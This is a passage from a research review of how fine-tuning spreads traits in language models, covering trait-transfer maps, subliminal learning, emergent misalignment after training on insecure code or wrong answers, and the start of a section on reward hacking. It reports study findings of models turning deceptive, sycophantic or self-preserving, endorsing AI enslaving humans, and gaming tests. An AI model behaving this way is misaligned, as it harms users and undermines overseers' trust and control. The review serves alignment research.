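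Qwen3.5-9B tends to drift towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the average change in score has a correlation of 0.88 with the base model's score minus the instruction-tuned model's. Hunter and colleagues suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes part of the character that the developer trained in. Both quantities subtract the same starting score, so errors in that score would inflate the correlation, but these errors should be small because each test has at least 100 questions. A general pull towards the middle of the scale could also contribute, though the correlation is still 0.72 with the starting score held constant.

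Training on neutral answers can also shift a model's traits towards those of the model that wrote them. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on neutral answers from three other models. Llama's traits shifted towards the writer's when the writer was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but for Nemotron the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the reference answers in the main experiment, so some of the SFT spillover may be a shift towards Claude's character, regardless of which trait was being trained.

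Training data can pass on a preference to a model even when the data has no visible connection to that preference, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told a model that it loved one of 30 colours and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction, and measured how much more likely the copy became to name each of the 30 colours as its favourite. Repeating this for every colour gives a 30-by-30 map.

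Early in training, the rows of this map look alike. Blue was the original model's usual answer, and after 43 training steps it had become less probable for 29 of the 30 colours, while most other colours had become more probable. Zhao and Zhong measure how much the rows differ using the map's effective rank, which is 1 if every row is a multiple of the same pattern. It rose from 1.09 at step 43 to 4.74 at step 471, as effects specific to each colour developed.

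This timing may matter for the traits too. Hunter and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on 50 answers in batches of eight, or about seven updates per trait. If shared changes generally come first, a map made from such short training would contain a lot of drift, and longer training might produce a more specific one. The comparison is loose, though, because number lists carry a far weaker signal than answers that show the trait openly.

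### Effects in the opposite direction

If spillover were symmetric, a developer could train a model to be power-seeking, see which desirable traits changed, and conclude that training for those traits would change power-seeking. This hardly works with SFT, where the effect of training one behaviour on another predicts the reverse effect at only 0.18. It works much better with GRPO, perhaps because GRPO strengthens answers the model already gives.

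When training on B lowers A, the forecast that raising A will lower B assumes that raising and lowering a trait have opposite effects. Hunter and colleagues had runs that lowered a trait for only seven of the 24 traits, and used those runs where they could. They also left out cases where trait A started so close to the end of its scale that training on B could barely have moved it.

Drift can also lower the figure of 0.18, because it can make two unconnected traits look linked in one direction. Since drift predicts SFT spillover so well, it probably causes some of the asymmetry in the SFT map. A fairer test would subtract each target's average effect before comparing directions, but the 0.18 was calculated without this correction.

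Zhao and Zhong subtract the row and column averages from their maps, then compare the maps with a score for how similarly two preferences shift the teacher's choice of numbers. This score is the same in both directions. Across 12 settings with colours, cities, animals and trees, its correlation with the maps ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. A symmetric score can reach 0.72 only if symmetric effects, including each trait's effect on itself, make up at least half of the squared variation (0.72² = 0.52). In that setting, the two directions therefore agree more than they differ once the averages are removed. At a correlation of 0.28, the minimum share is only 8%.

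### Which traits move which

The effects below come from SFT and are averages over the models in which the training succeeded:

| Trained trait | Effects on other traits |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | self-preservation +1.10 |
| Cooperation | compliance with harmful requests +0.84, punitiveness +0.62, agreeableness −0.52, caring about the user −0.52 |
| Risk affinity | compliance with harmful requests +0.65 |
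| Rule-based (deontological) ethics | self-preservation +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | spitefulness +0.56 |
| Honesty and humility | narcissism −0.59 |
| Narcissism | honesty and humility −0.08, spitefulness −0.05 |
| Power-seeking | honesty and humility −0.04, spitefulness +0.12 |
| Spitefulness | compliance with harmful requests +1.2, punitiveness +0.65, power-seeking +0.43 |

The largest effect of a harmless trait on a worrying one comes from training models to claim sentience. *Consciousness Cluster*, a separate study of models trained to claim that they are conscious, also reports changed preferences. Training on harmless traits raises self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait. Self-preservation could be a recipient of spillover, or it could rise under almost any fine-tuning, which would be drift.

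Cooperation training raised compliance with requests to harm, sabotage or retaliate against someone by 0.84. Training on other traits also raised compliance, by an average of 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B. If compliance drifted as much in the other two models, about a third of the 0.84 increase would be due to cooperation itself. Cooperation training lowered caring about the user less than the average training run did. These comparisons are rough, because the cooperation figures cover three models and the drift figures cover only one.

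SFT towards honesty and humility failed on Qwen3.5-9B, so the effect of that training on narcissism (−0.59) is based on two models. Headroom is unlikely to explain why narcissism training has such a small effect on honesty and humility. If Qwen3.5-9B was already so humble that training couldn't raise its score, it had plenty of room to become less humble, but narcissism training didn't reduce its humility much. The asymmetry looks real, but its size is uncertain because each trait was trained only once per model.

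Hunter and colleagues found that training towards spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training towards power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. Training towards narcissism and resource acquisition lowered spitefulness by 0.05 and 0.17 respectively. They describe spitefulness as "downstream of the dark cluster", meaning traits such as narcissism and power-seeking, but "upstream" would fit these results better, since "downstream" ordinarily refers to the thing that is affected.

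The description of spitefulness as "upstream" rests mainly on one pair of traits with published numbers in both directions, spitefulness and power-seeking. Other training can still affect spitefulness, since training towards virtue ethics raised it by 0.56. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that training spitefulness shifts some antisocial traits, while training the antisocial traits that people would expect to raise spitefulness doesn't raise it.

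Ranking donors and recipients properly requires the average of every row and column. Hunter and colleagues print their matrices as heat maps without numbers, so a ranking would have to use the data they released. The largest single effect they mention came from training a model to sound certain, which lowered agreeableness by 2.2, twice the effect of sentience claims on self-preservation. That drop in agreeableness would probably surprise most forecasters, and the forecast based on human personality had put it near zero.

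### Clusters of traits, and traits that overtake the trained one

Factor analysis is a method from psychology that looks for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among many test scores. Hunter and colleagues applied it to 19 of the traits, treating each altered version of a model as if it were one person taking a personality test. Three clusters came out and accounted for about half of the variance:

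| Traits that rise together | Traits that fall when these rise |
|---|---|
| Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking, sycophancy, claiming sentience, resource acquisition | – |
| Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | – |

The clusters were very similar across all three models, scoring at least 0.92 on a similarity scale where shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics did not fit well into any cluster. The analysis pooled all four ways of inducing a trait, and the SFT runs that raised a trait would have supported only one or two clusters on their own.

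Clusters are built from correlations, so they can't show which behaviour influences which. They can also mislead about individual effects. Training on virtue ethics with SFT made a model more spiteful, even though virtue ethics and spitefulness lie at opposite ends of the same cluster.

People who score high on one of the three "dark" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) tend to score higher on the other two. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models towards each of the three by training them to give the most extreme answers to personality questionnaires. The training sets had only 36 to 64 items. They then tested the models with a different questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. Subtracting the average scores of the original models from those of the trained ones gives a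 small directed map:

| Trained trait | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

Machiavellian training raised psychopathy more than it raised Machiavellianism, and narcissism training raised Machiavellianism and psychopathy slightly more than it raised narcissism. These side effects are about as large as the intended effects, whereas Hunter and colleagues usually found side effects a quarter of the size of the intended ones.

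The rankings in this map depend on how the effects are measured. In raw points, psychopathy is the main recipient, with an average incoming effect of 1.45, against 1.16 for Machiavellianism and 0.87 for narcissism. But the models started lower on psychopathy (2.16) than on Machiavellianism (2.73) or narcissism (2.65), so it had more room to rise. As a share of the distance to the top of the scale, psychopathy and Machiavellianism both gain 0.51, and narcissism 0.37. Machiavellianism is the strongest donor in raw points, but narcissism overtakes it when the outgoing effects are divided by the on-target effect. Only narcissism's rank as the weakest recipient stays the same after both corrections.

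The differences between directions are also small. The largest is between the effect of Machiavellianism on psychopathy (1.70) and the reverse effect (1.23). Scores within each group had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.3 points across only seven original models, so a gap of 0.47 could be noise. Lulla and colleagues also had to drop 20 psychopathy items for the GPT models to comply with OpenAI's rules, which may have weakened the psychopathy training.

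In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, narcissism training left spitefulness and humility almost unchanged. The difference probably owes much to the test. A model trained to answer one questionnaire like an unpleasant person will readily answer another the same way, and all the items on the three scales are unpleasant. The change did extend beyond questionnaires to moral dilemmas. When the harmful act was wrong on both a rule-based and a utilitarian view, the original models endorsed it 22% of the time and the Machiavellian ones 54%. But the models only had to give a number or a yes or no, whereas Hunter and colleagues scored free text.

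Zhao and Zhong found that a preference related to the teacher's often gained more than the teacher's own. They ran 30 versions of the experiment with different models, topics and kinds of data, each with 30 preferences. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's. The teacher's answer gained the most in the other 222, about seven times the 30 cases expected if the winner were picked at random from the 30 candidates. In 508 of the 900 cases, at least one answer from the same group, such as another shade of the same colour, gained more than the teacher's.

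When the teacher preferred vermilion, for example, the student became about 54,000 times more likely than a control model to answer "red", but only 17% more likely to answer "vermilion". These ratios depend heavily on the starting probability. "Blue" started at 88.5%, so its probability could have grown by 13% at most, too little to rank first by this measure. Zhao and Zhong report that related answers also overtake the intended one when they rank answers by final probability, though not always the same related answers.

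### Fifteen values induced with preference pairs

Hunter and colleagues wrote training answers for their experiment. In a May 2026 experiment, other researchers took theirs from four public preference datasets that developers already use. They had a language model label the values expressed in the answers, sorted the answer pairs by value, and used DPO to train eight models towards 15 values, one value at a time. The models came from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families and had 8 to 13 billion parameters. Three were base models, and the other five already had some training as assistants.

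Training for each of the 15 values made the models' language more empathic and more validating towards the user, even when the value had no obvious link to warmth, such as legality or privacy. Training for open-mindedness raised empathic and emotional language the most in the Mistral assistant model, and training for humour led it to claim to have a physical body.

Drift would also produce an effect that appears whichever value is trained. The public datasets may reward a warm tone in general, in which case training on a random selection of pairs would have had the same effect as training on any of the values. Comparing the trained models with the original models can't separate the effect of the values from that of the data they came in. A model trained on random pairs would have served the same purpose as the neutral runs of Hunter and colleagues.

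On 500 harmful requests, training for honesty, empathy, legality and privacy raised the refusal rate, while training for deception and violence lowered it. Training for creativity lowered it more than either. However, the training was much more effective for some behaviours than for others. With the DPO constant β at its lowest setting, which lets the model move furthest, creativity appeared in 51% of the answers of models trained for it, compared with 6% for deception and 3% for violence. Because the deception training produced so little deception, its effect on refusals is weak evidence of what a deceptive model would refuse.

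The training sets also differed in size, from 637 pairs to about 66,500, though the researchers elsewhere report more than 150,000 examples for curiosity, which doesn't fit that range. Values with more training data did not reliably appear more often in the answers. Justice had about 3,500 examples and appeared in about half of the answers or more at every setting, while curiosity stayed at or below 25%.

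Dividing each side effect by the on-target effect would correct for some of this, and Chen and Shen (2026) do so in *Value Alignment Tax* for changes in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. The ratio becomes unreliable when the training barely works, as with deception, because the denominator is then close to zero. For example, when Chen and Shen steered the model DeepSeek-V3.2 towards security with two, four and eight examples in the prompt, the on-target gains were only 0.08, 0.02 and 0.05. The same side effect of 0.02 would give ratios of 0.25, 1.0 and 0.4. Hunter and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding weak runs, but this leaves empty rows in the map.

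Chen and Shen also measured how much two values move together across test scenarios. This is a correlation, so it can't show which value affects the other. They trained or prompted towards only four of the ten values, so for most pairs they could measure an effect in one direction at most.

The refusal and language results for the 15 values are also harder to interpret because the researchers tested the trained models with a prompt that told them to express the value. Some of the effect of creativity on refusals may therefore come from the instruction to be creative. The combined effect is relevant to a developer who ships a model with a system prompt, but a transfer map of training effects needs the effect of training alone.

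The data on which values appear together have a similar problem, because they record how frequent each value was after training, not how much training changed it. In the base models, empathy was among the five most frequent values after training for 12 of the 14 other values, but after training for empathy, none of those 14 was in the top five. This could mean that training for other values increases empathy, but empathy may already have been frequent before training.

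When the researchers replaced DPO with ORPO, another way of training on preference pairs, the frequencies of the values a model expressed correlated at 0.95 on average. This result is less reassuring than it appears, because frequencies will correlate strongly if the same values are common in every version of the model. The researchers also used the same pairs of answers for both methods. Hunter and colleagues, who compared changes instead of frequencies, found a correlation of only 0.42 between SFT and GRPO.

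### Where the two experiments differ

The two teams got different results on refusals. Qwen3.5-9B complied with more harmful requests after most kinds of SFT, and even after neutral training. In the DPO experiment, training on most of the values that people would call positive made models refuse more. The data may explain the difference. Two of the four preference datasets were built partly to teach models to avoid harm, so an answer that counts as honest or lawful in them will sometimes be a refusal. Training on such answers would teach refusal directly, which would not be spillover in the strict sense.

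The two experiments also differ in how well they control for confounds. Hunter and colleagues gave every trait the same number of examples, tested for drift and screened their questions for overlap. The DPO experiment covers more models and uses data closer to what developers train on, but its sources differ in size, strength and origin. The controlled design is therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect between two traits. The DPO results are more useful as a warning that ordinary preference data may change a model's manner towards users, whichever value the developer selects for. Developers could easily miss this change in standard tests, because scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly moved.

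Both teams rely on judge models. Hunter and colleagues had a second judge re-score 1,200 answers, and the two judges agreed well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation for individual traits ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, so some columns of the map are less reliable than others. They compared the judge with human raters only in spot checks.

Spillover is harder to interpret between traits that overlap in meaning. Training for justice brought out fairness, and training for creativity brought out innovation. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that power-seeking and self-preservation also overlap, but they still count effects between such traits as spillover. An effect of justice training on fairness may be the same behaviour measured under two names. Such overlap should produce effects in both directions, so it makes spillover look more symmetric than it is between distinct behaviours.

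Hunter and colleagues also trained each trait in their main map only once per model and method. Agreement between models partly makes up for this, because an effect that appears in all three is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Small effects lack this support. One run is not enough to determine whether narcissism training lowers humility by 0.08 or not at all, or exactly how large the gap is between the two directions of any one pair.

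## Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data

The trait experiments trained models to show a disposition openly, in answers to many kinds of questions. Experiments on emergent misalignment instead train a model on one harmful task in one subject, such as writing code with security holes, and test for harmful behaviour in subjects the training data did not cover.

### Insecure code and its controls

The standard example comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding requests that never mentioned security. Each answer contained only code, with a security vulnerability that the assistant never acknowledged. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of held-out requests, which is the on-target effect.

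To measure spillover, Betley and colleagues asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They also used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and coherence, and discarded the incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, violent advice, and praise for Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues selected the questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

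Three controls help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become similarly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Because the code in the second control was identical, the researchers suggested that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. A third control model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests. Complying with harmful requests and volunteering harm are therefore separate behaviours, and each kind of training mostly affected only one.

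Fine-tuning on data without code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the 14,927 resulting examples. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The copy became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer inside a Python template, including some models that had seemed unaffected. Tests in plain conversation can therefore miss spillover that appears when a prompt resembles the training data.

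The first of these results appeared in a preprint in February 2025, and the models in it are now old. At the time, more capable models were worse affected. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models almost never did. That trend did not continue in models from 2026, whose results vary widely.

### Thirteen sources and eight targets

The widest comparison is EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested all 104 resulting models for eight harmful behaviours, with about 400 test items for each. Six of the datasets contain wrong answers about cars, careers, education, finance, law and science. The other seven contain insecure code, bad medical answers, wrong mathematics, misaligned political opinions, sycophantic answers, invented facts and openly evil answers.

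For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the bad answers from any drift caused by fine-tuning on those prompts. The table shows averages over all models and datasets. Its last two columns divide each change by the headroom, so 1 would mean every answer became harmful.

| Target | Rate before training | Change after harmful training | Share of headroom, harmful training | Share of headroom, controls |
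|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 54% | +21 points | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 29% | +19 points | 0.25 | +0.03 |
| Discrimination | 9% | +21 points | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0% | +23 points | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 1% | +21 points | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 6% | +16 points | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 23% | +11 points | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| CBRN risk | 6% | +5 points | 0.04 | −0.02 |

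CBRN risk means help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It shifted least, and deception shifted most for nine of the 13 datasets.

Much of deception's lead comes from the headroom correction. The models started with a high deception rate because the test pressures them to deny a fact that they have just been told or already know, so a rise of 21 points is a large share of the remaining room. Without the correction, deception rose as much as discrimination and abusive content, and slightly less than anti-human sentiment. But deception leads again when models trained on bad answers are compared with controls trained on good answers. Training on good answers lowered deception by 0.11, or roughly 5 points, so the gap between the two is about 26 points, compared with 23 for anti-human sentiment.

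The judge models are also least reliable on deception and CBRN risk, the two ends of this ranking. Domingues and colleagues compared their two judges with a human annotator on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges scored 0.44 and 0.36 on deception and 0.30 each on CBRN risk, against an average of about 0.6 for all behaviours. These figures come from about 22 answers per behaviour and a single annotator. A safer conclusion is that harmful training raised most of the eight behaviours by similar amounts, while sycophancy and CBRN risk changed less.

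The average shift in sycophancy was low, but it varied between tests. Models became more likely to match their answers to a user's stated politics (0.25 of the headroom) and to accept a user's wrong answer (0.13). They did not become more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" (0.005).

Fine-tuning on the sycophancy data caused an average shift of 0.33 and on the invented facts 0.31, both more than twice the shift from wrong financial advice. Part of that gap comes from the averaging. The averages for these two datasets leave out hallucination and two behaviours that barely move in general, CBRN risk and sycophancy. Leaving the same three out of the financial advice average would raise it by about a fifth, which is too little to explain a twofold difference. Sycophantic answers and invented facts therefore do seem to cause more spillover than bad financial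 advice.

Fine-tuning on insecure code had surprisingly little effect. Averaged over the eight models, it produced a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18. Its control is also the weakest in the study, because the secure-code and insecure-code datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. Mistral's Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control produced a shift above 0.09. For this model, some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

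A model can also give worse answers because it has become less capable. Fine-tuning on wrong legal advice lowered accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions by 10.6 points, compared with 1.9 points for wrong science answers. But the four behaviours that depend on getting a fact right were only weakly related to capability loss, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.27. Domingues and colleagues conclude that lost knowledge explains a small part of the shifts.

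### Models that barely moved

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of data. The eight models ranked in a similar order on most datasets. The rank correlation averaged 0.80 across pairs of datasets, though it was only 0.33 between wrong mathematics and bad medical answers. The next table shows each model's average shift and the on-target effects for the two datasets that train a behaviour EMERGE measures.

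| Model | Average shift | Hallucination after training on invented facts | Sycophancy after training on sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.995 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.974 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.831 | 0.455 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.672 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.930 | 0.535 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
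| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Model size doesn't predict the average shift. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B from April 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B from August, shifted least. The on-target effects suggest that this is because fine-tuning failed to instil the intended behaviours, rather than because developers have learned to prevent emergent misalignment. Training Qwen3.8-27B on invented facts did not make it invent more facts, and training it on flattery did not make it more sycophantic, so these results can't show whether either behaviour would spread once learned.

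Domingues and colleagues suggest that their LoRA adapters had limited reach in this model. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the adapters left unchanged. However, the researchers report that training converged and that the adapters were active during testing, so the model may have learned the bad answers but given them only on the subjects it was trained on. The on-target test would have missed this, because it used just 23 and 71 questions, all on other subjects. Testing the model on the training subjects, or training all of its weights, would help settle this.

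Gemma-4-31B is harder to dismiss as a failed run because its deception score rose by 12 points. Its other behaviours, including the two trained ones, hardly changed.

Recent models can also become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, another 2026 model from Alibaba, on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. When the training data contained the most wrong answers, more than 60% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model in EMERGE, came out in December 2025, later than five of the models that shifted less. However, it lost 6.7 points of capability, so its score probably overstates how misaligned it became.

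### Sycophancy and hallucination in both directions

Sycophancy and hallucination are the only two behaviours that EMERGE both trains and measures, so they are the only pair for which it could compare spillover in both directions. Domingues and colleagues report neither direction because their overlap filter removes every test question whose subject appears in even one training example, and both datasets cover many subjects. This leaves 28 of 400 hallucination questions for the models trained on sycophancy and 16 of about 400 sycophancy questions for those trained on invented facts, while the researchers require at least 100. Training on flattery about one subject and invented facts about another would leave enough questions to measure both directions.

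The published figures allow a rougher comparison of how much training on sycophancy and training on hallucination affect other behaviours. The average shift across the same five behaviours was nearly equal for the two datasets, at 0.33 for sycophancy and 0.31 for hallucination. But the on-target effect, averaged over the eight models, was 0.38 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination. Sycophancy therefore spread more relative to its on-target effect, with a ratio of 0.87 against 0.51. This is only a hint that sycophancy spills over more, because there were so few on-target questions.

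### A shared character

Harmful data may have such broad effects because it strengthens a general character the model can already play. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed this persona account in 2025 using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features. According to Betley and colleagues' summary of the work, training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on prompts unrelated to code.

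This account explains why the effect of training on insecure code also depends on what the user asked for. A helpful teacher might write insecure code for a class, so training on that conversation does not necessarily strengthen a malicious character. The account also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, since a mostly helpful dataset is poor evidence of malice.

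In EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues removed the average differences between datasets and found that a single pattern, in which all eight behaviours rise together, explained 77.5% of the remaining variance. This is consistent with the account too, but the variance comes from differences between models. If training worked better on Ministral than on Qwen3.8, all eight behaviours would rise together even without a shared character. Deception and CBRN risk followed the common pattern least.

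In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suspect that the persona idea describes a correlation more than a mechanism. Models learn from human writing, so they learn which harmful statements tend to occur together. Fine-tuning might just make those statements more likely again after safety training had suppressed them. In support, they found that fine-tuned models tended to score worse on the questions where their pretrained versions also scored worse, though the correlation was modest, averaging about 0.3.

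Loss of safety training can't be the whole cause of the misalignment. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which has no such training to lose, and it became misaligned. The comparison is imperfect because this model answered every question with code. The researchers therefore had to set their questions inside a web-programming task, where insecure code and a misaligned answer can be hard to tell apart.

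Zhang and colleagues also trained one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and another on the most downvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers had the larger effect. The persona account doesn't easily explain why the upvoted answers had this effect, since good chemistry answers shouldn't strengthen a toxic character, so some of the misalignment is probably drift. In EMERGE, by contrast, training on good answers had almost no harmful effect. The forum answers may have differed more from the models' usual writing than the EMERGE controls did, but neither study tests this.

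### The kind of task

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of harmful training depend greatly on the task, such as whether the model learned to give bad advice or write bad summaries. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They trained models on the harmful answers from one dataset at a time and tested each model on all 12. If harmful training only strengthened a general character, the task should have made little difference.

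Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The tasks differed as sources too. These are the percentages of misaligned answers, averaged over all 12 tests, including the one that matched the training:

| Trained task | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
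|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 69.4 | 62.7 |
| Advice | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| Critique | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Summarising | 22.7 | 24.2 |

The choice of subject made much less difference. In OLMo-3-7B, the averages for the three subjects ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

Summarising may be a weak donor partly because harmful summaries are hard to teach. A summary leaves little room for harm unless it misreports the text, whereas advice can be both fluent and dangerous. Askin and colleagues had a judge model, which saw no replies, rate how much opportunity each prompt gave for a coherent harmful answer. Prompts with higher ratings later drew more misaligned answers. This opportunity works like headroom, except that it depends on the question rather than the model's starting score.

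One test of spillover in both directions used copies of Qwen3-14B trained to imitate the output probabilities of a misaligned teacher model, a method known as distillation. When the teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring, the copy was misaligned on 65.2% of medical tutoring prompts and 25.8% of sports summary prompts. When the teacher had learned to write harmful sports summaries, the copy was misaligned on 24.5% of sports summary prompts and 8.5% of medical tutoring prompts.

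The effect from tutoring to summarising is therefore three times the reverse effect, but tutoring was also learned more strongly. Dividing each effect by its on-target rate gives 0.40 and 0.35, which is nearly symmetric. This assumes that all the rates started at zero. If they started at 6.7%, the average for Llama-3.1-8B before training, the ratios would be 0.33 and 0.10, and tutoring would again appear to have the stronger spillover. Whether this pair is asymmetric therefore depends on a few percentage points of misalignment before training.

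A model can become misaligned without training on harmful text. In the same distillation experiments, Askin and colleagues filtered out misaligned answers before the copies learned from them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a group of teachers that averaged 83.3% misaligned answers produced copies that averaged 57.6% to 71.5%, depending on the method. On mathematics prompts, the copies reached only 24.5% to 31.8%. The teacher largely determined which tasks the copies were misaligned on, and the prompts determined how much of the teacher's misalignment they acquired.

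### How well the model learned

Training strength matters for harmful data as it does for traits. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased as the loss on the harmful training data fell. They then tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned risky financial advice equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. On more than 200 test questions, the least misaligned run with an equal or lower loss was only about 2 to 4 points better on a 100-point scale.

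Stopping training early doesn't look promising either. Betley and colleagues compared versions of a coding model trained on secure and insecure code, testing them every ten training steps. The two versions began writing different code before step 40, but a clear difference in misalignment appeared only after it. Coding performance then kept improving as misalignment rose, so there was no obvious point at which the model had fully learned the skill without the spillover.

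How well a model learned a task before harmful training may also affect how far the harmful behaviour spreads. Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, and arbitrarily called one of them misaligned. They trained a small model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then retrained it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one setting. The better the model had originally learned a task, the further the change spread to other settings. This pattern weakened but remained when they divided the spread by the on-target effect. The evidence comes from six tasks in an artificial language, so it only suggests that real models may behave the same way.

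They suggest that a model uses the same computation for a well-learned task in every setting, so a change made in one setting carries over to the others. A poorly learned task may rely on separate habits for each setting. Skilled models would therefore be more vulnerable to spillover, which agrees with the early results from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But this doesn't explain why spillover would occur from code to opinions about humanity, since the two hardly seem to share a computation.

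### Answers the model does not believe

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that the harm comes from training a model to make statements that conflict with what it otherwise represents as true. They wrote wrong but not dangerous answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted them into five levels by how wrong they were. In all four subjects, the lower the probability Qwen3.6-27B assigned to the wrong answers before training, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on the questions from Betley and colleagues. In mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% with mild errors to more than 60% with the worst.

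After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words but still preferred the right ones on multiple-choice questions. The researchers see this inconsistency as the likely cause. But on this evidence alone, the wrongness of the answers could equally be the cause, because the most wrong answers are also the hardest to believe.

In their next experiment, the researchers chose 12 recent facts that the model knew and wrote false versions of each in two ways. For one dataset, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a description of a world in which the claim was true. They removed these prompts before training. For 11 of the 12 facts, the dataset based on the described world caused less misalignment. The more strongly a model still represented the true fact after training, the more misaligned it was.

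This experiment is good evidence that the same falsehood can have different effects, but weaker evidence that belief is the reason. A simple classifier that counts words could distinguish the two datasets, so they also differed in style. For example, answers written under an order to lie may sound more evasive, and the model may have learned that style.

The other explanations don't easily account for this result. Models trained on the coherent story adopted the false fact more fully but misbehaved less, so better learning doesn't always mean more misalignment. The loss results from Zhang and colleagues probably hold within a dataset, where every run learns the same answers, and shouldn't be used to compare datasets. The persona account doesn't explain the difference well either, because persona vectors, which measure traits in a model's activations, gave the two datasets about the same score.

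Disbelief can't explain every case either, because number sequences containing 666 and insecure code make no false claims. The intent behind the answers explains more of the evidence. Someone who hides a security flaw or knowingly gives a wrong sum is deceiving the user, while someone who writes insecure code for a class is not. But "intent" here means what a human reader would infer from the data, and nobody has shown that the models compute anything like it.

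The results for wrong mathematics also conflict. In EMERGE, training on wrong mathematics produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the original eight questions, although it raised deception by 0.31 of the headroom. It also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22.6 points, so the training clearly had some effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got a rate of more than 60% with the same kind of data. Their worst answers were close to nonsense, which may account for much of the difference, but the models and training settings also differed. Wrong mathematics can't have a single place in a ranking of donors until someone trains the same models on both datasets.

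### Reward hacking

Few developers would knowingly train a model on harmful answers, but they can reward bad behaviour by accident. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how training scores answers, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A model that discovers such a trick during reinforcement learning will learn to use it.

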